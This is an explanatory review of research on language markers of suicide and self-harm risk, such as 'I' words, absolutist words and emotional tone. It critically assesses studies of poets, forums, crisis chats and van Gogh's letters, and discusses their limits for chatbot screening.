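# Language markers of suicide and self-harm risk, and their use in AI chatbots

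## What the markers are and how they are measured

Anyone who is thinking about suicide or self-harm should contact a local crisis line now, or the emergency services if the danger is immediate.

A language marker of suicide risk is a measurable feature of text whose frequency varies with the writer's state or risk. Psychologists have concentrated on three kinds: how often people refer to themselves, how often they use words that allow no exceptions, and how the emotional tone of their writing shifts. Researchers looked for these patterns in notes, diaries and letters, and later in online forums. The markers are now relevant to AI chatbots because people in distress write to them. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that up to one in eight US adolescents turn to chatbots for mental health support. A company could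 use markers to decide when its chatbot should show a helpline.

### Ideation, attempts, deaths and self-injury

The word "suicidal" covers several different things. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to active planning. A suicide attempt is nonfatal self-injury with some intent to die. *Definitions*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also counts as an attempt an act that could have caused injury but did not. Death by suicide is death from a self-inflicted injury with intent to die. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without that intent, often to relieve acute emotional pain.

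Only intent to die separates a suicide attempt from non-suicidal self-injury, and records often leave intent out. CDC's *Self-Directed Violence Surveillance* (2011) proposed standard terms because of "considerable confusion about how to define the phenomenon", but the confusion has continued. US health agencies search patient records with shared queries, and one named "Suicide Attempt v1" captured a wide variety of self-harm because most diagnosis codes do not specify intent. Its revision has a more accurate name, *Self Harm v1* (2026). A study that tests a model against "attempts" from such records may be measuring self-harm more broadly.

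These groups also differ greatly in size. *Identifying differences between those with suicidal ideation-with-action, compared to ideation alone* cites a systematic review in which 2.6% to 37% of people with ideation went on to attempt suicide. *Neurobiological basis of suicidal behavior* reports a World Health Organization estimate of more than 20 attempts for each death by suicide.

Suicidal ideation and suicide attempts also have different predictors. *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier survey research in which depression greatly raised the risk of ideation but did not further raise the risk of an attempt among people who already had suicidal thoughts. The conditions that predicted an attempt in this group were those involving agitation or poor impulse control. *Risk and protective factors for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*,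 a 2026 meta-analysis of studies that followed Chinese university students over time, found a similar pattern. Depressive symptoms and earlier ideation were associated with later ideation, but only earlier non-suicidal self-injury, and neither of those two factors, had a statistically significant link with attempts. A non-significant result does not prove that there is no link, and attempts are rare enough to be hard to study. Still, a marker that tracks depression could be fairly good at identifying people with suicidal thoughts but poor at predicting which of them will act on those thoughts.

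### The theories behind the markers

The self-reference rate is the share of words that are first-person singular pronouns (I, me, my, mine, myself). Researchers count these pronouns because of cognitive models of depression, which *My Sadness* summarises. According to these models, depressed people turn their attention inward and give extra weight to negative information, so they should use more "I" words and more negative emotion words.

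The link between depressive symptoms and the use of "I" words seems to depend on what a person is writing about. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, analysed texts by 457 students who spent three minutes writing about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of, with matching music. Students with more depressive symptoms used more "I" words and more negative wording in the sad memories. Neither measure was associated with symptoms in the happy memories.

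Frequent use of "I" words is also probably not specific to depression. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) pooled 4,754 participants from six laboratories and found a small, reliable link between the two. That link shrank substantially when the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to negative emotion, but the link between "I" words and negative emotion remained when they controlled for depression. Frequent "I" words therefore look more like a sign of proneness to distress than of any one disorder, let alone of suicidal thoughts.

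Depression often brings social withdrawal too, and a withdrawn person might use fewer affiliation words, such as "we" and "together". Tuck and colleagues cite research on text messages in which these words became rarer as depressive symptoms rose. In their own study of students, they found no reliable link between affiliation words and depressive symptoms in either kind of written memory. Withdrawal may show more readily in messages to friends than in a memory written for a researcher.

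Absolutist words, such as "always", "nothing" and "completely", allow no degrees or exceptions. *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory behind this marker to cognitive therapy, specifically Aaron Beck's cognitive model, in which distorted habits of thought shape how a depressed person sees the self, the world and the future. One such habit is all-or-nothing thinking, such as concluding "I always fail" after failing an exam.

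Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018), in *In an Absolute State*, turned this idea into a word list. They brainstormed more than 300 candidates, kept the 22 most common in pilot texts, and asked two clinical psychologists and three linguists to sort them. The judges did not accept "anything", "need" and "needed" as absolutist, which left 19 words. Such words are attractive as markers because they reflect a writer's style more than the topic, and people seldom choose them deliberately. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found no significant difference in how often the words appeared across forums on topics as different as asthma, cancer and problems at work.

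Emotional tone is the balance of positive and negative wording in a text. Measuring a shift in tone requires at least two texts by the same person. A shift is a within-person change, meaning a change from the person's own usual level, and it bears on when that person is at risk. Evidence about who is at risk comes from between-person differences, which are differences between groups of people. Someone who has written gloomily for years has a negative tone but no shift. A high rate of pronouns or absolutist words may also be a lifelong habit.

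The interpersonal theory of suicide concerns beliefs more directly related to suicide than the markers above. Van Orden and colleagues propose that the most dangerous form of suicidal desire arises when people believe both that they are a burden on others and that they do not belong. In earlier work by the same group, even people with a strong sense of not belonging showed no raised ideation unless they also felt like a burden. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* explains that, in this theory, the two beliefs lead to passive ideation, and hopelessness about them can turn it into an active desire to die. Van Orden and colleagues say that the sense of being a burden is, in the vast majority of cases, a misperception that therapy can change.

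The theory treats the capability for suicide as separate from the desire for it. Capability means a lowered fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain, which develop through repeated painful or frightening experiences. This is a problem for text analysis, because sentences about loneliness and burden bear on desire, but there is no obvious reason why capability should show in a person's choice of words.

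Saltz and Leibowicz also distinguish explicit statements that a person wants to die from implicit signals, such as a remark about being a burden or feeling cut off. Pronoun rates are also implicit, but they are much harder for a friend to notice than a remark about being a burden. Hardly anyone would notice that "I" had gone from six words in a hundred to eight.

### Counting words: a worked example

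Many of these studies use LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that reports what percentage of a text falls in each word category. It compares every word with more than 100 built-in dictionaries, which are lists of words, word stems and similar items (LIWC, *How It Works*). One word can count in several categories. Researchers can also load their own lists, as Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone did. Hunter and Grant write in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective* that the program is meant to analyse the form and function of language in a single automatic step, treating the presence of a word as evidence of a psychological state.

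Here is an invented passage of 40 words:

> My brother says I never lose at chess. Not completely true: I lost twice on Sunday, and I nearly died of embarrassment. In my story, the defeated king sighs, "Nothing is left for me," and always asks for another biscuit.

Six of the 40 words are first-person singular pronouns ("I" three times, "my" twice, "me" once), so the self-reference rate is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. Four are absolutist words ("never", "completely", "nothing", "always"), a rate of 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found an average of 1.8% absolutist words in forums on suicidal ideation, so word counts alone could make this cheerful chess player seem at risk.

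But none of those four words expresses an all-or-nothing judgement by the writer. "Never" is the brother's claim, "not" cancels "completely", and "nothing" and "always" are a fictional king's words, as is "me". "Died" is used as a joke, though a count based on a dictionary of death words would include it.

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone corrected for part of this problem by listing common false positives and subtracting them from the total. The list covers negations ("not completely"), qualifiers ("almost completely") and greetings ("hello everyone"). In the chess passage, this correction removes one word and lowers the figure to 7.5%. It does not address quotation or fiction, and the two researchers had to assume that the remaining errors fall evenly across groups. That assumption is reasonable for comparing averages over more than 6,400 forum members, but it does not help with a single message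 from one person. Translation adds ambiguity, because a word may have several meanings in the new language. Bauer and colleagues counted words from a German version of the list in recorded speech, and German "ganz" can mean "completely" or merely "fairly".

The passage is also so short that each word adds 2.5 percentage points, so a single "always" would put the writer above the average for the suicidal ideation forums. LIWC's own guide calls the program "a relatively crude instrument" and advises scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words. It argues that errors matter less in longer texts, where someone who is "mad for her" will probably use other happy words and few angry ones. Tuck and colleagues excluded texts of 40 words or fewer, and Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone used only posts of at least 100 words, but a single chat message is often shorter than that.

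How often people use first-person singular pronouns also depends on the setting. *Predicting Mental Health Status in Remote and Rural Farming Communities* analyses text-based counselling sessions, and in more than half of them these pronouns made up between 9.2% and 13.8% of the words. People who come to talk about themselves say "I" a lot. Confident, high-status people tend to use fewer "me" words, according to LIWC. A raw rate therefore means little without a baseline from the same kind of conversation, and preferably from the same person.

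Ptaszynski, Zasko-Zielinska and colleagues (2021) ran into the context problem on a large scale when they applied LIWC to Reddit posts that trained annotators had labelled. Most earlier studies had associated death-related words with suicidal posts, but these words are also common in gaming channels. In this dataset they were informative only in combination with certain other categories, including first-person pronouns and language about the future. Ptaszynski and colleagues concluded that the lack of context makes LIWC unsuitable for psychological research, and proposed replacing its dictionaries with AI classifiers. Their conclusion seems right for single messages but too harsh for comparisons between large groups.

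A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case text that shows possible suicide or self-harm risk and text that doesn't. Many classifiers are now language models, which process the chess passage differently from a word counter. A language model splits the text into small pieces, represents each piece as a long list of numbers, and adjusts those numbers based on the other pieces. As a result, "completely" has a different representation after "not" than it has alone. The quotation marks, the phrase "in my story" and the biscuit also influence the output. A capable model would very probably classify the passage as harmless.

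A model that takes context into account is harder to check than a word count, which anyone can redo (six pronouns in 40 words is 15%). Nobody can work out by hand why the model gave a message a particular score, and a small change in its instructions may change the score. Context can also mislead, because a person who jokes about suicide sometimes means it.

### Three tasks, and the words for scoring them

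Ptaszynski and colleagues distinguish general talk about suicide, including the work of journalists, scientists and artists, from what a person says or writes as their suicidal thoughts develop. This distinction helps separate three tasks that tend to be grouped together as "detecting suicide risk".

Recognising suicidal content means deciding whether a message is about suicide. A student's essay on prevention counts, and so does a message from someone worried about a friend. Careful human readers can usually tell from the text alone.

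Judging a present state means deciding whether the writer is suicidal now. Researchers cannot tell this from the text alone, since the essay writer probably is not suicidal and someone who never mentions suicide may be. They need an outside check, ideally a clinician's assessment with a structured tool such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Even a correct judgement can go out of date quickly. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability within a single conversation.

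Only later events can show whether a prediction of an attempt or a death was right. Past attempts and self-injury are the strongest predictors, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Clinicians who have it still cannot predict an attempt with any certainty. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

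A system could catch nearly every message that mentions suicide and still be useless for predicting who will attempt it, so any accuracy figure needs a label naming the task.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that a detector flags. It matters most to a worried relative, who wants to know whether the system will notice someone in danger. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the detector leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flags that are true cases, which matters to the person who has to respond to an alert. The base rate is the share of true cases among all the people or messages checked. When true cases are rare, even a detector with high sensitivity and high specificity can produce mostly false alarms, because a small share of the many non-cases can outnumber the true cases.

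A trigger is the point at which a flag makes a system do something, such as show a helpline or alert a person. Setting the trigger at a lower score reaches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are not. How low to set it depends on what the system does next. An unneeded helpline number briefly irritates the reader, while an unneeded police visit can do real harm. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines for fear of being held in hospital against their will.

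## Comparing groups of writers: pronouns and absolutist words

Most research on language markers compares people at risk with other people at a single point in time. The findings are therefore differences between people, which can help identify who is at risk but not when they are at risk.

### Poets and suicide notes

In *Word use in the poetry of suicidal and nonsuicidal poets*, Stirman and Pennebaker (2001) used LIWC to compare about 300 poems by nine poets who had died by suicide and nine who had not. They matched the poets in pairs, such as Sylvia Plath with Denise Levertov and Anne Sexton with Adrienne Rich, and took poems from the early, middle and late parts of each career. The poets who died by suicide used more words about the individual self and fewer words about the collective, such as "we". Stirman and Pennebaker took this as support for a social integration model of suicide,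 in which people at risk are detached from others and preoccupied with themselves.

UT Austin News' *The language of poets could serve as linguistic predictors of suicide* (2001) reports that poets who died by suicide used "I" at a higher rate throughout their careers, not only in the period before death. The rate therefore could not be used to identify when a poet was most at risk. The two groups of poets did not differ in how often they used happy or sad words, and both used more positive words than negative ones.

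The other findings are less certain. UT Austin News reports that words about communication, such as "talk" and "listen", became rarer over the careers of the poets who died by suicide and more common in the other group. But in their abstract, Stirman and Pennebaker claim only that the "direction of effects" fitted the model, and PsyBlog's *Why Attempt Suicide?* reports that changes over the poets' careers supported neither of the two theories tested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scanning Literary Verse for Literal Clues to Suicides*, the poets who died by suicide also used more death-related words, a result not included in the abstract.

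Nine pairs is a very small sample. Even if pronoun use were unrelated to suicide, one group or the other would score higher in at least seven of the nine pairs about 18% of the time. The difference may also partly reflect literary style. Plath, Sexton and John Berryman are famous for confessional poetry, which relies on the first person, although Robert Lowell, in the comparison group, was a confessional poet too. Pennebaker told the Los Angeles Times that text analysis is not a sure way to identify poets at risk.

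Researchers who study suicide notes at least know what happened to the writer. In *Paradoxical positivity*, Leavitt, Hong and Walker compared the notes of 38 people with equal numbers of blog writings on depression, suicidal thoughts and food. The notes contained fewer markers of distress than the blogs on depression and suicidal thoughts, and more positive emotion words than any of the blogs, even those about food. Leavitt and colleagues suggest that a decision to die may go with lower distress, but their study design cannot establish this. A simpler explanation is that notes are usually letters to people the writer loves, and such letters contain affectionate words whatever the writer feels. Also, only a minority of people who die by suicide leave a note, and their writing may differ from that of the others. Warm or calm wording is therefore not evidence that a person is out of danger.

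### Absolutist words in 63 forums

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone counted their 19 absolutist words in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 English-language forums, which they found through Google searches such as "asthma forums". They aimed to collect 30,000 words per forum, used only posts that opened a discussion, and merged each member's posts into one text.

The first of three studies compared 19 control forums with six on anxiety, six on depression and four on suicidal ideation. The control forums covered asthma, diabetes, cancer and general topics, with separate sites for women, men, students and pensioners. Absolutist words made up 0.97% of the text in the control forums on average, 1.45% in both the anxiety and the depression forums, and 1.80% in the suicidal ideation forums.

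The two researchers express these gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical value is from its group's average). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, and the height difference between men and women is around 2. They report values of 3.14 or more between the control forums and each of the other three groups, and of 1.71 or more between the suicidal ideation forums and the anxiety or depression forums.

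In their second study, Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone tested whether absolutist words reflect all-or-nothing thinking or just distress. They compared forums for borderline personality disorder and eating disorders, which both have well-documented links to all-or-nothing thinking, with forums for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and schizophrenia. Negative emotion words were about equally common in the two sets. Absolutist words were more common in the borderline forums (1.47%) than in the PTSD and schizophrenia forums (1.13% and 1.14%). The rate in the eating disorder forums was 1.25%, significantly higher than in the schizophrenia forums but not the PTSD forums. Cancer forums, whose members also have many reasons for distress, had rates similar to the other control forums. These results are decent evidence that the word list measures something other than distress, though the eating disorder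 result is weak.

For the third study, Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found seven "recovery" subforums, where people who feel they have come out of depression post about their progress and encourage others. These posts had more positive emotion words than those of any group in the first study, but their rate of absolutist words was still 1.31%, closer to the depression forums than to the controls. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone suggest that absolutist thinking may be a vulnerability that exists before an episode of depression and outlasts it, or a "scar" that the episode leaves. Recovered members may also have kept the habits of a forum they had been reading for years. Under any of these explanations, a detector based on absolutist words would keep flagging people after they had recovered.

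Negative emotion words were more common in all three groups of mental health forums than in the controls, but Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone note that they were "paradoxically" less common in suicidal ideation forums than in anxiety or depression forums. The difference from the depression forums was close to zero, and only the difference from the anxiety forums was statistically significant. LIWC counts anxiety words as negative emotion words, and people on anxiety forums write about anxiety, so the topic alone could explain much of that difference.

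Topic matters even more for death words, since people on a forum about suicide can be expected to mention death. These words separated the suicidal ideation forums from every other group far better than absolutist words did, with a d of 8.08 against the controls and more than 5 against the anxiety and depression forums. Absolutist words have no such obvious connection with the subject, and they still distinguished the groups after the researchers controlled for pronouns, negative emotion and LIWC's own list of "certainty" words. "I" words were more common in all three groups than in the controls, but about equally common in each of the three, so they did not distinguish suicidal ideation from anxiety or depression.

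### Why the forum effects are so large

Absolutist words averaged 1.80% among members of suicidal ideation forums, with a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points, and 0.97% among control members, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The gap of 0.83 points is a little under one standard deviation. A d above 3 would mean that almost every member of a suicidal ideation forum used absolutist words more often than almost every control member, which these figures rule out.

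The difference arises because the published effect sizes were calculated across forums rather than individual members. Assuming about 29 degrees of freedom (the number of independent pieces of information behind a test) approximately reproduces those values from the paper's test statistics. That number is consistent with an analysis of the 35 forums in the first study, but not of their 3,867 members.

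An invented example shows why this inflates the effect. Suppose individuals in two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on average, which is a small difference. If researchers sort each group into batches of 100 people and treat each batch's average as one data point, the gap between the groups stays the same. But the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it, so the batch averages vary only a tenth as much as the individuals did. The same gap is now 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3 standard deviations.

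That calculation assumes that chance in who lands in which batch is the only source of variation. Real forums also differ in their moderators, their regulars and their habits of speech, which keeps their averages further apart. Here the inflation is about fivefold, as the published averages and standard deviations for members show:

| Comparison | Published d (between forums) | Approximate d between members |
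|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and control | 3.24 | 0.55 |
| Depression and control | 3.14 | 0.55 |
| Suicidal ideation and control | 4.56 | 0.95 |
| Suicidal ideation and anxiety | 1.74 | 0.35 |
| Suicidal ideation and depression | 1.71 | 0.34 |

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone report the gap between the recovery and control forums as 0.37 in their main analysis, and as 1.88 to 2.30 in a check that left out one forum at a time. Leaving out a forum cannot make an effect five times larger, so the two sets of figures must be on different scales.

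Treating the forum as the unit is defensible because members of a forum read and imitate one another, and a test that ignored this would overstate the amount of independent evidence. But the resulting effect size describes differences between forums, not between individual members. The difference between members, 0.95, is still large by the usual standards. If the rates followed bell curves, a randomly chosen member of a suicidal ideation forum would use absolutist words more often than a randomly chosen control member about 75% of the time. Compared with a member of a depression forum, the figure would be about 60%, where 50% would mean no difference.

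Even the smaller figures compare forum members whom nobody had assessed. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone could not check who the posters were, and some people on the depression forums must have had suicidal thoughts too. The suicidal ideation group came from only four forums. The result held when the researchers removed each forum in turn, so no single forum produced it, but something common to all four could have.

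### The same markers in individual people

In the doctoral thesis *The impact of absolute thinking on wellbeing*, Al-Mosaiwi (2019) replicated the basic findings on absolutist words in French, Spanish, German and Russian. This is encouraging, but it is not an independent replication, because Al-Mosaiwi helped devise the word list.

An independent test on individuals found a much smaller effect. Entwistle, Hoemann and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury*, studied 992 Reddit users who said they had borderline personality disorder. Trained raters identified posts in which these users disclosed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or non-suicidal self-injury. The researchers excluded those posts and measured the language of the users' other posts, so that the wording of the disclosures could not create the link by itself.

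The rate of absolutist words had a correlation of 0.11 with how often a person disclosed recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with recent self-injury was 0.01. This difference is useful because few markers separate the two. "I" words correlated with both, at 0.16 for recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour and 0.11 for recent self-injury. Entwistle and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they ran (16 word categories against four outcomes), but these links were strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Since everyone in the sample reported a disorder with its own link to all-or-nothing thinking, the correlation for absolutist words might be higher in a more mixed group.

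The evidence from speech is weaker. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* compared recordings of veterans with and without suicidal ideation, which averaged 71 words each. Veterans with suicidal ideation used slightly more possessive pronouns and superlative adverbs, but no language feature stayed significant after the researchers corrected for the number they had tested. The groups also did not differ in their use of positive or negative emotion words. The recordings were so short that the study could easily have missed a small effect.

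There is much more person-level evidence on "I" words, although most of it concerns depression. Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, pooled 21 correlations from 3,758 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13. They included many unpublished results, which tend to be weaker, but found that publication made no difference to the size of the correlation. The six-laboratory project *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* found a similar correlation of 0.10. The link held for "I" and "me" but not for "my", and it disappeared when people were communicating about impersonal matters. Tølbøll (2019), in *Linguistic features in depression*, reviewed 26 papers and also found differences in the use of "I" words, as well as positive and negative emotion words. The link with depression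 is small, but it is more secure than most findings in this field.

The setting closest to a chatbot is krisenchat, a German crisis service where trained volunteers reply to young people by text message. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* (Efe, Baldofski and colleagues, 2024) analysed 661,131 messages from 6,962 krisenchat users, who were mostly female and 17 years old on average. Counsellors noted whether suicidal thoughts or behaviour came up as a concern. The table compares the resulting correlations with those from the Reddit study.

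| Marker | Young people in chat counselling (Efe and colleagues) | Reddit users with borderline personality disorder (Entwistle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "I" words | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| "We" words | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Negations ("no", "not", "never") | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Negative emotion words | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Absolutist words | not reported | 0.11 |

All of these correlations are too weak to be of much use for screening individuals. In the chat service, negations had the strongest correlation with suicidal thoughts (0.18). Unlike most markers, they did not also correlate positively with depression (−0.06). But part of the 0.18 may come from disclosures, because Efe and colleagues counted every message, and a person who writes about not wanting to live has to use a negation. In the Reddit study, which left disclosures out, the correlation was less than half as large. Negations also overlap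 with absolutist words, since "never" is both.

Negative emotion words correlated with depression (0.12) and anxiety (0.15) in the chat service but hardly at all with suicidal thoughts. Perhaps nearly everyone who contacts a crisis service is upset, so suicidal users barely stand out. Caution is also warranted because the counsellors used no standard questionnaire and the correlations were not adjusted for gender, although female users used more "I" words than male users (11.7% against 10.8%). Efe and colleagues nonetheless suggest giving counsellors a word counter. It might do no harm as a prompt to ask more questions, but a counsellor would learn far more by asking directly about suicidal thoughts.

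Brown, Bendig and colleagues (2019), in *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?*, came closer to judging whether someone is currently suicidal. They interviewed 52 young Instagram users by chat, all of whom had posted pictures of self-injury and had thought about suicide at some point. Twenty-five had suicidal thoughts on the day of the interview and 27 did not. Because the two groups had similar histories, this comparison is harder and more useful than one with healthy people.

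In the interviews, people with current suicidal thoughts used more negative emotion words (1.95% against 1.57%, d = 0.66), but pronouns did not differ significantly. In the same people's Instagram captions from the previous four weeks, no marker differed significantly, and negative emotion words were if anything slightly rarer in the group with current thoughts. The sample is too small to rule out modest effects. The interviews also asked about suicide, so people with current thoughts had more painful things to report. Still, the same people's results differed between private interviews and public captions, so a threshold set in one setting may not work in the other.

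Comparisons of single posts have a different weakness, because the words being studied can influence how the posts are rated. *A linguistic analysis of suicide-related twitter posts* (O'Dea, Larsen and colleagues) found more first-person pronouns in tweets that experts had rated "strongly concerning" than in tweets they had rated safe to ignore. An expert who reads a tweet about suicide will want to know whether the writer means themselves, and "I" is the most obvious clue, so the pronouns may have contributed to the ratings.

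### Suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour

A marker that distinguished people who act on suicidal thoughts from those who only have them would be more useful than any of the markers above. A 2022 review of 75 studies, covering 279,032 people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, looked for such differences in speech and writing. About two-thirds of the studies examined vocabulary, and some of these also examined first-person singular pronouns. Roughly a quarter examined the sound of speech, and only four examined grammar.

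According to the review, more intensifiers and superlatives predicted suicidal thoughts. Suicidal behaviour was associated with more pronouns, nouns and prepositions, fewer modifiers and numerals, and changes in verb use. Many absolutist words, such as "completely" and "totally", are intensifiers, so these findings would link absolutist words to suicidal thoughts and pronouns to suicidal behaviour.

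The other evidence only partly fits this division. The poets who died by suicide did use more "I" words, and the link between absolutist words and disclosures on Reddit mostly concerned thoughts. But "I" words were also linked to those disclosures, and the suicide notes, which come from people who certainly acted, had fewer markers of distress than blogs by people with suicidal thoughts. The reviewers call for more work on whether each marker is specific to thoughts or to behaviour. Comparing people who have attempted suicide with people who have only thought about it would settle the question, if the study used the same kind of text for both groups. Otherwise, differences between a study of clinical interviews and a study of forum posts may be due to the type of text.

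### Race, language and region

Most of these findings come from English, and some may not hold for all English speakers. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared Facebook posts with self-reported depression in a matched sample of Black and white Americans. "I" words were associated with depression in the white participants but not the Black participants. MLO's *Analysis of social media language using AI models predicts depression severity* (2024) reports that first-person pronouns and negative emotion words were about three times more predictive for white people, and that standard language models could not predict how severe a Black person's depression was.

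The reason is disputed. *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024), a published reply, objects to the suggestion that depression may not show in Black people's language. De Freitas points out that Facebook is very public and that people who face prejudice have additional reasons to discuss mental illness only in private. If he is right, the markers might work better in a private chat with a counsellor or a chatbot, but this is untested. The original study also concerned depression, so it does not show whether links with suicidal thoughts vary in the same way. Meanwhile, a company that set a threshold using posts by white users would have good reason to expect it to miss more Black users in distress.

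Another difficulty is that Chinese speakers can leave out the subject of a sentence when the context makes it clear, so they can talk about themselves at length with few words for "I". Huang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of First-Person Singular Pronouns in Detecting Suicidal Ideation*, analysed psychiatric interviews in Cantonese with 319 adults, 38 of whom had suicidal ideation, defined broadly to include feeling that life is not worth living. They separated four grammatical roles: "I" as subject, "me" as direct object ("everyone hates me"), "me" as indirect object, and "my". All four were associated with depression, but only "me" as direct object was associated with suicidal ideation after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and current depression.

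Huang and colleagues suggest that "me" expresses a passive sense of being a target, while "I" presents the speaker as someone who acts. The evidence for this is thin. They tested 12 language features in a sample with only 38 cases, and one key result cannot be right as printed, because the estimate (1.20) lies outside its confidence interval (2.57 to 3.47). Their best models reached an AUC of 0.57, which means that, given one person with suicidal ideation and one without, a model would score the person with ideation higher 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

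In Chinese text counselling, "I" words were not linked even to depression. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling*, followed 82 clients through 735 sessions, with a questionnaire on depression and anxiety before each one. Clients used about as many "I" words whatever their scores, but more negative emotion words when their scores were higher. Ma and colleagues suggest that this may be because Chinese speakers often drop the subject of a sentence, because their culture is more collectivist, or because counselling is already about the client, so a distressed person doesn't need extra "I" words. The last explanation could also apply to anyone who opens a chatbot to talk about their problems, in any language. However, "I" words did go with depression in the German chat service, which also provided counselling, though the link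 was weak (0.08). The Chinese study had also screened out applicants with marked symptoms, which makes any link harder to find.

Absolutist words may be a better marker across languages than pronouns, since their use does not depend on whether speakers leave out subject pronouns. Spanish and Russian speakers also often leave them out, and Al-Mosaiwi found the absolutist pattern in both languages.

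*Absolutist Words From Search Volume Data Predict State-Level Suicide Rates* (2020) used the absolutist list to build an index from Google searches in each US state and compared it with suicide rates from 2004 to 2017. States with a higher index had higher suicide rates (a standardised coefficient of 0.22), and the index also predicted rates within one year (0.16). Both links held after the researchers adjusted for state characteristics and historical trends.

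The people who typed absolutist words were not necessarily the people at risk. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had higher literacy, yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country, because they had settled in states where other people read well. Similarly, absolutist searches and suicide could both be more common in some states without being linked in any individual. Searches are also poor evidence of how someone thinks, since a person who types "totally" may be looking for a song.

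## Following the same person up to a crisis

To learn whether someone's language changes before a crisis, researchers need the date of the crisis, text from the days or weeks before it, and text the same person wrote at a calmer time. They rarely have all three. A survivor may remember the date of an attempt only roughly, and a forum post about suicidal thoughts is dated exactly but may have been written long after the thoughts began. The date matters because a marker that changes only after an attempt can't help predict it.

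### Van Gogh's letters

The longest personal record in this research is the correspondence of the painter Vincent van Gogh. In *Paint it Black*, van Emmerik and Hamaker (2017) used LIWC to analyse 663 letters, mostly in Dutch or French, from between June 1880, when he took up painting, and his death in July 1890. They expected more "I" words and fewer "we" words as his troubles mounted after he moved to Arles, in the south of France, in February 1888. He arrived optimistic and planned to found a community of artists there, but then he fell out with the painter Paul Gauguin, began to have attacks of illness and spent repeated periods in hospital.

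They tested this with change-point analysis, which fits one straight line to the measurements before a given date and another to those after it. The second line does not have to start where the first one ends. If *t* is the number of years since the move (negative for earlier letters), the model for the percentage of "I" words in a letter is:

- before the move: *a* + *b₁t*
- after the move: *a* + *c* + *b₂t*

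Here *b₁* and *b₂* are the yearly trends and *c* is the jump at the move. Some versions of the method search the data for the date that fits best. Van Emmerik and Hamaker fixed the date in advance, so they could not choose one because they liked the result. They also adjusted for the language of each letter and for whether van Gogh was writing to his brother Theo.

Before the move, his use of "I" words showed no significant trend. After it, "I" words rose by 0.68 percentage points a year and "we" words fell by 0.23 points a year. But much of this trend only reversed a sudden change at the move itself, when "I" words dropped by 0.95 points and "we" words rose by about 0.4 points. At that rate, by his death 29 months after the move, his use of "I" words was only about 0.7 points above its level just before the move, or about two extra "I" words in a 300-word letter.

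Individual letters also varied widely around these lines. The whole model, including language and addressee, explained only 4% of the variation in "I" words, but 23% for "we" words. A reader could not have told from the pronouns in a single letter from 1890 that anything had changed.

The analysis cannot show a shift shortly before death either, because it fits a straight line over 29 months, which assumes the same rate of increase throughout. It also cannot show what caused the rise. Once van Gogh had lost his housemate and was writing to his brother from hospital, he had less occasion to say "we" and more reason to write about himself, whatever his risk of suicide. Researchers also study van Gogh partly because of how he died. Van Emmerik and Hamaker cite a similar study of the Italian writer Cesare Pavese, whose diary contained more and more "I" words in the year before he died by suicide,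 but he too was studied because of his death. Interpreting either result would require the same analysis of people who went through comparable troubles and survived.

### Text messages before an attempt

The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research Finds Text Messages Can Help Predict Suicide Attempts* describes a study that made a better comparison, between different periods in the same person's life. Glenn and colleagues collected 189,478 text messages from 33 people who had attempted suicide. The participants dated their attempts from memory, along with periods of lower risk, such as when they had suicidal thoughts but made no attempt. The researchers compared the two weeks before an attempt with two-week stretches of that person's lower-risk periods. Comparing each person only with themselves cancels out lifelong habits of speech.

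Glenn and colleagues looked at both average levels and trends within the two weeks. No feature's average level distinguished the period before an attempt from all the others, but some trends differed. As an attempt approached, anger words ("hate", "mad", "annoyed") increased more and positive emotion words decreased more than in the lower-risk periods. The results for self-focus were weaker. An earlier analysis of the same messages found a steeper rise in self-focus before attempts, but comparisons with the individual kinds of lower-risk period gave mixed results, and the published study does not report this rise as specific to attempts.

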